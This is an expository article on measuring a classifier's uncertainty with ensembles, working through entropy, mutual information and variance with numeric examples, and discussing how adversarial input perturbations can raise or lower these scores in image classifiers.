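# Entropy, mutual information and variance as measures of a model's uncertainty, and how easily an adversary can manipulate each

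## Ensembles, two kinds of uncertainty, and attacks by small changes to the input

Uncertainty quantification gives each of a model's predictions a number for how uncertain the prediction is. A hospital that sorts scans by computer might send every scan with a high number to a doctor and accept the computer's predictions for the rest. Entropy, mutual information and variance are three common measures of uncertainty. Each is computed from several predictions for the same input, which come either from several models or from one model run many times with some randomness. All three are low when the predictions agree on one clear answer. Because these measures depend on the input, a person who can alter the input can also alter them.

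### What one probability vector leaves out

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives a vector of nonnegative numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the vector has ten entries, and an entry of 0.97 for "7" looks like 97% certainty.

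A single network's softmax output can greatly understate the uncertainty in its prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class example. The training data cover only the middle of the input axis, but the fitted function has a large value at a point far outside that range, so softmax gives one class a probability of 1 there. Many other functions fit the training data about as well and take quite different values at that point. Suppose the trained network gives a logit of 10 and an equally good alternative gives −10. The probabilities for the same class are then 0.99995 and 0.00005, and someone who has only the first network sees only the first figure. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports a real case in which ResNet50, a standard image network, gave 86.9% and 94.95% confidence to two wrong answers on ImageNet-A, a collection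 of difficult photographs.

A flat vector is also hard to interpret. The network may output (0.5, 0.5) because the training set had many inputs like this one, half of them labelled each way. It may also have been trained on nothing similar and produced (0.5, 0.5) by chance. Ten networks could distinguish these cases. If all ten output (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the two classes are equally likely. If five output (1, 0) and five output (0, 1), they disagree completely, although the average is still (0.5, 0.5).

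### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a handwritten mark that could be the digit 5 or the letter S. The two can look so alike that no amount of practice settles which one the writer meant. The paper's epistemic example is judging by appearance whether a mushroom is poisonous. A novice is uncertain, but learning about mushrooms reduces the uncertainty.

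The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than deep learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects them to an old division between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief. Later writers on modelling proposed splitting total uncertainty into these two parts, and machine-learning researchers took up the terms in the 2010s. Much later work cites Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2019 survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for the distinction. The survey ties the distinction's importance to practical applications and their safety requirements.

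The common textbook claim that more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty holds only when the type of model and the information it receives are fixed. If the classifier also receives the rest of the word around the ambiguous mark, most of the doubt between 5 and S goes away. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the distinction as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty.

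### Getting several predictions for one input

Bayesian model averaging is the principled way to represent missing knowledge about a network's weights. One begins with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible setting w of the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior p(w | D), which is high for settings that the prior and the data together favour. One then averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

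p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input and y is the class. If the training data poorly constrain the answer at x, parameter settings that disagree there have similar posterior weight, so the predictions inside the integral vary widely. As the amount of data grows without limit, the posterior concentrates and this variation disappears.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a practical neural network. According to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that many researchers treat as the gold standard, is in practice limited to models with a few hundred thousand weights. Practitioners therefore use a modest number of weight settings, called members, and take the plain average of their probability vectors, called the mean prediction. Most work on attacks gets members in one of two ways that need little computation.

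Of the two methods, Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step to prevent it from fitting the training set too closely. Gal and Ghahramani kept dropout on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times, and treated each run as a member of an ensemble. They argued mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. In one experiment, they gave a small digit-reading network twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran each image 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the remaining five 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of the leading class varied between runs across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which a single run would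 not have shown.

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) started each network from different random weights, shuffled the training data differently for each, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They recommended five networks by default. They gave every network the full training set because random resampling leaves each one with only about 63% of the distinct examples and made their results worse. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian methods, though later researchers have read it as a rough form of Bayesian model averaging.

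Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, where every answer had to be wrong. The entropy of the mean prediction on letters rose as they added members to the ensemble, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave confident answers for some letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. Members trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and a score based on their disagreement then stays low.

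Deep ensembles are still the leading method. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto gold standard, but caution that their advantage narrows once each member's probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual explanation for the advantage is that networks trained from different starting points settle into quite different solutions, whereas dropout runs all stay near one solution and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. This ranking is based on ordinary test inputs and natural shifts in the data, so it may not hold when someone alters an input on purpose.

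### What the scores are for

Most uses of an uncertainty score compare it with a threshold. In selective prediction, as Feng and colleagues define it, the system computes a score for the input, gives its prediction if the score is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise rejects the input. A rejected input can go to a person. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the doubtful ones to a clerk. Raising τ lets the system handle more inputs alone, but it also tends to make more errors on them.

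A second use is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, such as the letters in the digit test. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be highest on these inputs. Researchers usually grade a score on this task by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be flagged gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two kinds in the wrong order.

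An attacker facing a threshold τ only has to move an input's score across it, and the score has to change very little if it is already close to τ.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In most work on images, ε limits the change to each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

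Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n even when the limit on the change to each input stays the same. As an illustration, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by about 10.5, enough to take a two-class probability from under 1% to over 99%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

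To choose the signs in a real network the attacker uses the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that increases a chosen quantity. For ordinary adversarial examples that quantity is the loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel at once by the full budget, ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. Even so, when Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

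Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which sets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Attackers often begin from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested a network trained on attacked images as a defence, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 85.1% of clean pictures correctly, but still fell to 54.4% after 100 steps of PGD.

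Both methods can also target uncertainty if the attacker replaces L with the uncertainty score and takes steps that raise or lower it. When the members are random, as with Monte Carlo dropout, Feng and colleagues advise attacking the loss of the average prediction, because averaging the members' separate gradients often gives a weaker attack. An evaluation that uses the weaker attack can make a model look safer than it is.

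Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights and can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or craft the change on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to resist FGSM, and it still misclassified 17.9% of the examples crafted on it directly and 19.6% of those crafted on a different, undefended network. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have given no extra protection in this case.

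### What an attacker on uncertainty wants

An uncertainty score, unlike a class label, has no correct value to compare against. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the attack by its effect: it breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and likely error. The attacker searches within the perturbation budget for the change that makes the score as low or as high as possible. The predicted class may stay the same throughout, in which case monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

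An over-confidence attack lowers the uncertainty score, which damages the system's integrity because it accepts inputs it should have rejected. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a tool that counts people in surveillance video and reports an uncertainty with each count. In very poor light the count may be far too low, but the uncertainty is high, so the police officers on duty know to disregard the count. If an attacker lowers the reported uncertainty, the officers trust the low count, and a dangerous crowd can build up without a response.

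An under-confidence attack raises the uncertainty score and reduces availability, because good inputs go to review. Ledda and colleagues (2024) describe a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data suffice for a diagnosis. An attacker can raise the uncertainty for every patient without medical knowledge or knowing the right diagnoses. The hospital then orders unnecessary analyses, and the backlog delays the patients who need them.

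An attacker might also combine these two aims, for example by raising the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowering that of wrong ones, which requires knowing which predictions are correct. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) pursues the same two aims beyond images, against networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The hospital and crowd-counting cases both assume that someone can alter the data before the model receives it, which is more plausible in some installations than in others.

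Someone choosing an uncertainty score for such a system therefore needs to know how well it works on inputs that no one has manipulated, and how well it holds up under attack. This includes how far an attacker with a given budget can raise or lower entropy, mutual information and variance, and whether the attacker can change one without changing the others.

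## Computing entropy, mutual information and variance from an ensemble's predictions

To compute predictive entropy, mutual information and ensemble variance for a single input x, we need one probability vector from each of the ensemble's M members. We write pₘ(k) for the probability that member m gives to class k, out of C classes. As a running example, we use two classes and four members, which give class 1 the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

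### From four vectors to three scores

The first step is to average the vectors class by class, which gives the mean prediction:

p̄(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

In the example, the average prediction is (0.65, 0.35). The averaging has to come after the softmax. Averaging the logits instead would give class 1 a probability of 0.70, and it can make the computed mutual information negative, although true mutual information is never negative. For example, if one member outputs (0.5, 0.5) and another outputs (0.9999, 0.0001), averaging their logits gives about (0.99, 0.01), and the mutual information computed from that vector is −0.29.

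The second step is to take the entropy of the mean prediction. The entropy of a probability vector p is

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the example's predictive entropy of 0.647 is close to the top of the scale.

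The third step goes back to the separate vectors, takes the entropy of each, and averages the results. This expected entropy is 0.456 nats in the example. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information, 0.192 nats (the rounded figures would give 0.191):

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Ensemble variance needs no logarithms. For each class, take each member's squared distance from the mean prediction, average over the members, and then add up the classes:

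V = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))²

This gives a variance of 0.0825 for class 1. The two classes' probabilities sum to 1, so class 2 has the same variance, and V, the sum of the two variances, is 0.165.

| Member | Probability of class 1 | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from the mean prediction (nats) | p(1 − p) | Squared distance from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.168 | 0.09 | 0.0625 |
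| 2 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.168 | 0.09 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.16 | 0.2025 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.456 | 0.192 | 0.145 | 0.0825 |

The divergence column shows a second way to reach the mutual information. Because p̄ is itself an average of the members' vectors, the predictive entropy equals −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln p̄(k). Subtracting the expected entropy from this leaves

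mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln( pₘ(k) / p̄(k) )

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from member m to the mean prediction, which measures how far one probability vector is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two vectors are equal, so mutual information is zero exactly when all members give the same vector. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) gives the same short proof, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies mutual information as the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members' predictions. In the example, the fourth member contributes more than half of the total.

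For the ten networks that all output (0.5, 0.5), predictive entropy and expected entropy are both 0.693, and mutual information and ensemble variance are both 0. For the ten that split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), predictive entropy is still 0.693, but expected entropy is 0, mutual information is 0.693 and ensemble variance is 0.5.

### What a label would teach about the weights

Mutual information entered this field through active learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled to learn the most from few labels. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. The expected reduction is the parameters' current entropy minus their expected entropy once the label is known.

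The four members can stand for the possible parameter values. Before the label is known, each member is the right one with probability 1/4, so the entropy over the four is ln 4, or 1.3863 nats. If the label is class 1, Bayes' rule weights each member by the probability it gave to class 1. The weights are then 0.346, 0.346, 0.231 and 0.077, with an entropy of 1.2701. If the label is class 2, the weights are 0.071, 0.071, 0.286 and 0.571, with an entropy of 1.0547. The mean prediction gives the two classes probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so the expected entropy after the label is known is 1.1947. The expected drop is 0.1916 nats, the same mutual information as before.

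The direct calculation is infeasible for a real network because the parameters have too many dimensions for their entropy to be computed, and each possible label of each candidate input would require a new posterior. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information, which means that the label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label. This let them compute predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which requires only entropies over the classes and a single posterior. They called the criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks inputs for which the ensemble's average prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions. *BatchBALD* (2019), which extends the criterion to choosing several inputs at once, likewise explains that the first term must be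 high and the second low.

Predictive entropy alone is a poor criterion for choosing which points to label. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner using it keeps selecting points near the boundary between classes, or where the labels are noisy, even if the model has already learned all it can about those regions.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied the subtraction to Bayesian neural networks and called expected entropy the aleatoric part and mutual information the epistemic part, labels that are now standard. One test used 750 training points drawn from three clusters, with noise that changed along the input axis. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not identify those gaps.

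They then used each score to choose new training points for 150 rounds and measured the log-likelihood on separate test data (higher is better). On the problem with varying noise, mutual information reached −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. The gap was wider on a simulated system with more complicated noise, where mutual information reached 1.18 and total entropy 0.57. On a third problem, where the noise had two peaks, the results were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because total and epistemic uncertainty happened to rise in the same places.

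Houlsby and colleagues had a different purpose for the score than judging predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises BALD for rewarding inputs that would settle parameters the model is very unsure about, even when those parameters hardly affect the predictions anyone cares about. Wimmer and colleagues note that the symmetry of mutual information lets people read it as uncertainty about the label, although they dispute on other grounds that it measures epistemic uncertainty well.

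*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number n of training examples grows, so doubling a large training set roughly halves it. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true probabilities, which nobody can check for a practical network.

### The variance has its own split

Ensemble variance is also one part of a larger total. Fix a class k and let Y be 1 if the true label is k and 0 otherwise. If Y equals 1 with probability p̄, its variance is p̄(1 − p̄). This total splits as

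p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where the average and the variance run over the members. To see why, add and subtract the average of p²: the left side is p̄ − p̄², and the right side is (p̄ − average of p²) + (average of p² − p̄²). In the example, 0.2275 = 0.145 + 0.0825. Adding the two classes gives a total of 0.455, of which 0.29 is the average variance within members and 0.165 is the ensemble variance.

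Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this split class by class and explain why it closely resembles the entropy split. Both are based on the penalty a forecaster should expect. Suppose one of the four members is correct, but the forecaster does not know which. The best forecast is then the mean prediction, and its expected penalty is the total uncertainty. If the forecaster learned which member was correct, they would switch to that member's prediction and expect a smaller penalty. The reduction is the epistemic part, which equals the mutual information when the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the variance when it is the squared error.

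The class-by-class form shows which classes the ensemble's members disagree about. Sale and colleagues applied it to scans of cancer patients. For one patient with several tumours, the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a good deal about lung cancer and lymphoma. A single total for the scan would not have shown that more labelled scans of those two diseases would help most.

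### Regression

In regression the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each member usually outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², which describes how much noise it expects around that mean. The law of total variance then gives

Var(y) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

with μ̄ the average of the members' means. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Suppose three members predict tomorrow's temperature with means of 20, 20 and 23 degrees and variances of 1, 4 and 4. The average variance is 3. The means average 21 and lie 1, 1 and 2 degrees away from it, so their variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The total is 5.

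These figures are in squared degrees. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to the original units, which gives about 1.73, 1.41 and 2.24 degrees here. The first two don't sum to the third, so anyone subtracting one part from the total has to do it before taking square roots.

The aleatoric part is only as accurate as the members' variance outputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that these are hard to train reliably. The usual loss gives less weight to examples for which the network predicts a large variance. Where the network fits the data badly, training can therefore increase the predicted variance instead of improving the fit, and the model's error is then counted as noise.

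Entropy and mutual information are harder to compute for regression, because the mixture of the members' bell curves has no simple formula for its entropy. Depeweg and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring random samples, but cautioned that this becomes difficult when the output has many dimensions. Variance is a fair substitute when each member's prediction is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), variance and mutual information diverge when the predictions have several peaks, heavy tails or strongly varying noise.

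### How closely variance follows mutual information

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) asked why ensemble variance had worked in practice for detecting attacked inputs in classification, even though it seemed ad hoc. They approximated the mutual information by replacing ln p with p − 1, its tangent line at p = 1. Each term p ln p then becomes p² − p. The linear terms cancel between the members and their mean, leaving exactly the ensemble variance V. In the example, V is 0.165 and the true mutual information is 0.192.

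The line p − 1 is a poor match for the logarithm at small probabilities. At p = 0.1 the logarithm is −2.30 and the line gives −0.9. Expanding p ln p around each class's own mean works better. The first-order term averages to zero, because the members' deviations from their mean cancel, and the second-order term gives

mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ (variance of class k) / p̄(k)

For the four members this is ½ (0.0825/0.65 + 0.0825/0.35) = 0.181. Jain and Bates derive the same expression for large training sets and credit the two-class version to David MacKay (1992). That version divides the variance of one class's probability by 2p̄(1 − p̄), which again gives 0.181.

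Dividing by the mean matters most for rare classes. If half the members predict a 1% probability for a rare disease and the other half predict 3%, the variance is only 0.0001, the same as for a common disease with predictions of 49% and 51%. But for the rare disease, one prediction is three times the other. After division, the rare disease contributes 0.0025 nats to the mutual information and the common one 0.0001, a ratio of 25 to 1. The exact contributions are 0.0026 and 0.0001.

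The underlying problem is that the variance of a class can never exceed p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is its mean probability, so a class with a mean probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 however much the members disagree about it. Toure and Stephens (2026) call this boundary suppression in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They use each class's term in the approximation as a separate score, and tested this on 39,970 photographs of retinas, where missing a severe case of diabetic eye disease is much worse than a false alarm. They measured the share of accepted severe cases that the network had graded as not needing treatment. Summarised over all thresholds, the score for the severe grades cut this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Much of that gain may come from scoring only the severe grades, since mutual information and variance cover all the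 classes.

The approximation can also fail badly for the rare classes it is meant to help. If one member in a hundred assigns a class a probability of 1 and the rest assign it 0, the class has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0099. Its approximate contribution is then 0.495 nats, but its exact contribution is 0.046. Adding more terms does not reliably improve the estimate. In the four-member example, the third-order term moves the estimate from 0.181 to 0.167, further from the true value of 0.192, and the fourth-order term then moves it to 0.194.

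Toure and Stephens therefore use the third-order term as a warning. For each class, they divide its size by that of the second-order term and distrust the approximation when the ratio is above 0.3, a cut-off they describe as task-dependent. The ratios are 0.09 and 0.17 in the four-member example, and about 33 for the lone member in a hundred. Since the exact mutual information takes hardly more computation, the approximation is mainly useful for understanding how the scores relate and seeing which class the disagreement concerns.

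Mutual information in nats is never smaller than the ensemble variance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability vectors is at least half the square of their summed absolute differences. That quantity is at least the sum of their squared differences. Applying this bound to each member's prediction and the ensemble mean, then averaging over the members, gives the result. A very low mutual information therefore guarantees a low ensemble variance, but a low variance gives weaker assurance of low mutual information, because disagreement about improbable classes can have little effect on the variance.

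On ordinary data, choosing between variance and mutual information often makes little difference. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tried to detect pictures of house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs. Variance reached an AUROC of 0.761 and mutual information 0.760. With networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, variance reached 0.882 and mutual information 0.895.

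### What goes wrong with few members

The maximum mutual information depends on the size of the ensemble. Mutual information measures how much the predicted class reveals about which member produced it, so it can't exceed the ln M nats needed to identify one of M equally weighted members. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With ten classes, an ensemble of five members can reach at most 1.609 nats, and an ensemble of ten at most 2.303. A threshold tuned on an ensemble of one size may therefore be wrong for another.

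A small ensemble also limits the values that mutual information can take when every member is completely certain. With five members and two classes, the only possible values are 0, 0.500 and 0.673, for votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Mutual information can fall between these values only if at least one member is uncertain.

The restriction is severe when all the members are confident. Suppose four of five members give class 2 a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 0.02. Predictive entropy is 0.026, expected entropy is 0.020 and mutual information is 0.006. All the uncertainty comes from one member disagreeing with the others, yet three quarters of it counts as aleatoric. Christensen and colleagues proved that, with two classes, no other set of predictions from five members with the same predictive entropy gives higher mutual information. They conjecture a similar limit for more classes, and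 simulations support it. In their experiments with image networks of 4 to 41 million weights, larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding members raised that share.

A small ensemble also underestimates disagreement on average, because its members' predictions lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. If the members are independent draws from a larger population of networks, the variance formula above averages (M − 1)/M of the population's variance, which is 75% for four members and 80% for five. Mutual information shrinks by about the same factor when the disagreement is small. Expected entropy is a plain average, so it has no such bias. A small ensemble therefore tends to underestimate epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

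Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the variance, which in the example raises it from 0.0825 to 0.11 per class. Christensen and colleagues corrected mutual information with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each member left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias. For the four members in the example, the standard jackknife formula raises the mutual information from 0.192 to 0.255. Four members are too few for a precise estimate, since the mutual information is 0.253 without the third member and 0.059 without the fourth.

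Deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members. Wimmer and colleagues expect ensembles this small to systematically miss less common predictions, which distorts the epistemic part of the uncertainty estimate most.

### Units and conflicting names

Papers often report entropy and mutual information in different units. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) uses base-2 logarithms, which give values in bits. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the example's predictive entropy of 0.647 nats is 0.934 bits and its mutual information of 0.192 nats is 0.276 bits. A system that rejects inputs with mutual information above 0.25 would accept this one if its code used nats and reject it if its code used bits.

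The value of the variance also depends on the convention used. Smith and Gal average it over the classes, which gives 0.0825 in the example, while Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, sum it, which gives 0.165. With a thousand classes, the two results differ by a factor of a thousand. Both conventions rank inputs in the same order, so the AUROC is unaffected, but readers need to know which one a paper uses to interpret a threshold or a reported change in the score. The choice between M and M − 1 as divisor matters less as the ensemble grows, and at thirty members it changes the result by about 3%.

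"Predictive variance" has two meanings. Sheikholeslami and colleagues use it for the variance of the members' outputs around their mean, which is the epistemic part. In regression, it commonly means the variance of the outcome, including noise. For the temperature forecast, the variance is 2 under the first meaning and 5 under the second. An attacker who increased every member's predicted noise without changing any member's mean would raise the second figure but not the first.

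The label "aleatoric" also needs checking against the formula, particularly in work on attacks. If the formula is the entropy of the mean prediction, the score measures total uncertainty and may rise only because the ensemble members disagree more. Suppose an attack changes ten identical predictions of (0.9, 0.1) into five of (0.9, 0.1) and five of (0.1, 0.9). Predictive entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, while expected entropy stays at 0.325. If predictive entropy were labelled "aleatoric", the attack would wrongly appear to have made the input more ambiguous.

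## Judging whether the epistemic and aleatoric parts measure what they claim to

A score computed with the right formula may still not measure what its label suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew an input's true class probabilities. Nobody knows those probabilities for a real photograph, so researchers can't compare expected entropy and mutual information with the correct values. Instead, they have worked out how such scores should behave and checked whether they behave that way.

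### Six requirements

With two classes, each ensemble member gives one value of p, the probability of class 1. Together, the members represent a belief about how plausible each value of p is. Wimmer and colleagues proposed six requirements for scores computed from such a belief, and Sale and colleagues later checked whether the variance split meets them. The table covers the requirements on the epistemic and aleatoric parts, some of which also apply to total uncertainty.

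| Requirement | Expected entropy and mutual information | Variance split |
|---|---|---|
| No score is negative | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when only one value of p is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest when every p is equally likely | No | No |
| Epistemic uncertainty rises when the belief spreads out around the same mean | Yes | Yes |
| Aleatoric uncertainty rises when the whole belief moves towards p = 0.5 | No | Yes |
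| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the whole belief moves without changing shape | No | Yes |

Mutual information fails the last requirement because it depends on where the members' predictions are as well as how far apart they are. Members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while members at 0.8 and 1 have 0.075. The effect is much smaller in Wimmer and colleagues' example, where beliefs spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 give 0.027 nats and beliefs spread evenly over 0.45 to 0.85 give 0.030. (They print 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure should be 0.043.) Whether this is a fault is debatable. A probability of 0.8 allows one exception in five while a probability of 1 allows none, and the same sensitivity lets mutual information detect disagreement about a rare disease that variance barely reflects.

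Expected entropy can fail the requirement about moving towards 0.5 when one member is far from the rest. For example, if five members are at 0.65 and one is at 0.05, lowering all six by 0.045 brings their mean from 0.55 to 0.505, but expected entropy falls from 0.573 to 0.564. This happens because the lone member moves close to certainty, and its entropy falls by more than the other five members' entropies rise in total.

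Wimmer and colleagues also say that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean, but this seems mistaken. Their example goes from two members at 0.45 and 0.95 to a belief in which every p is equally likely. The mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5, so the example doesn't test the requirement, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193. Sale and colleagues, a group that includes Wimmer, later proved that mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Mutual information is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. With the mean fixed, this divergence is a convex function of a member's prediction, so replacing one member with a pair, one on either side of it, raises the average.

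### When every probability is equally likely

The most serious objection concerns a learner that knows nothing. Statisticians often represent this by treating every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mean prediction is then 0.5 and predictive entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Expected entropy is the average of H(p) over the interval:

∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 2 ∫₀¹ −p ln p dp = 2 · ¼ = 0.5

That leaves 0.193 of the 0.693 predictive entropy for mutual information. So 72% of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although the learner has seen no data. When two ensemble members are certain of opposite classes, predictive entropy is also 0.693, but all of it counts as epistemic.

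Wimmer and colleagues think this is the wrong way round, because the learner with two opposite members already knows that the outcome isn't random and that only two possibilities remain. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

A defender of mutual information can reply that it was meant to measure how much a learner can expect to learn from a label, not how ignorant the learner is. With two opposite members, a single label shows which one is right. If every p is equally likely, a first label of class 1 only moves the predicted probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and predictive entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.637. Even unlimited labels would leave the learner with the entropy of the true p, which has an expected value of 0.5.

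Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make this reply precise and show its limits. If enough data would single out one setting of the parameters, mutual information is the learner's best estimate, by squared error, of how far its predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. But that estimate can be far off when the learner knows almost nothing. The entropy would fall by 0.693 if the input always belongs to class 1 and not at all if the true p is 0.5, but the learner's estimate is 0.193 in both cases.

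The disagreement is over whether a uniform distribution over p can represent complete ignorance of p. For a learner who knows that a machine drew p uniformly at random from the interval, an expected entropy of 0.5 is a sound forecast. A learner with no idea about p can only place the true aleatoric uncertainty between 0 and 0.693. Both learners have the same distribution, so they get the same scores. Sale and colleagues concede that the requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory. The defender seems to be right about what mutual information measures, but that doesn't justify the label "epistemic", because a low value doesn't mean that the model has learned the answer.

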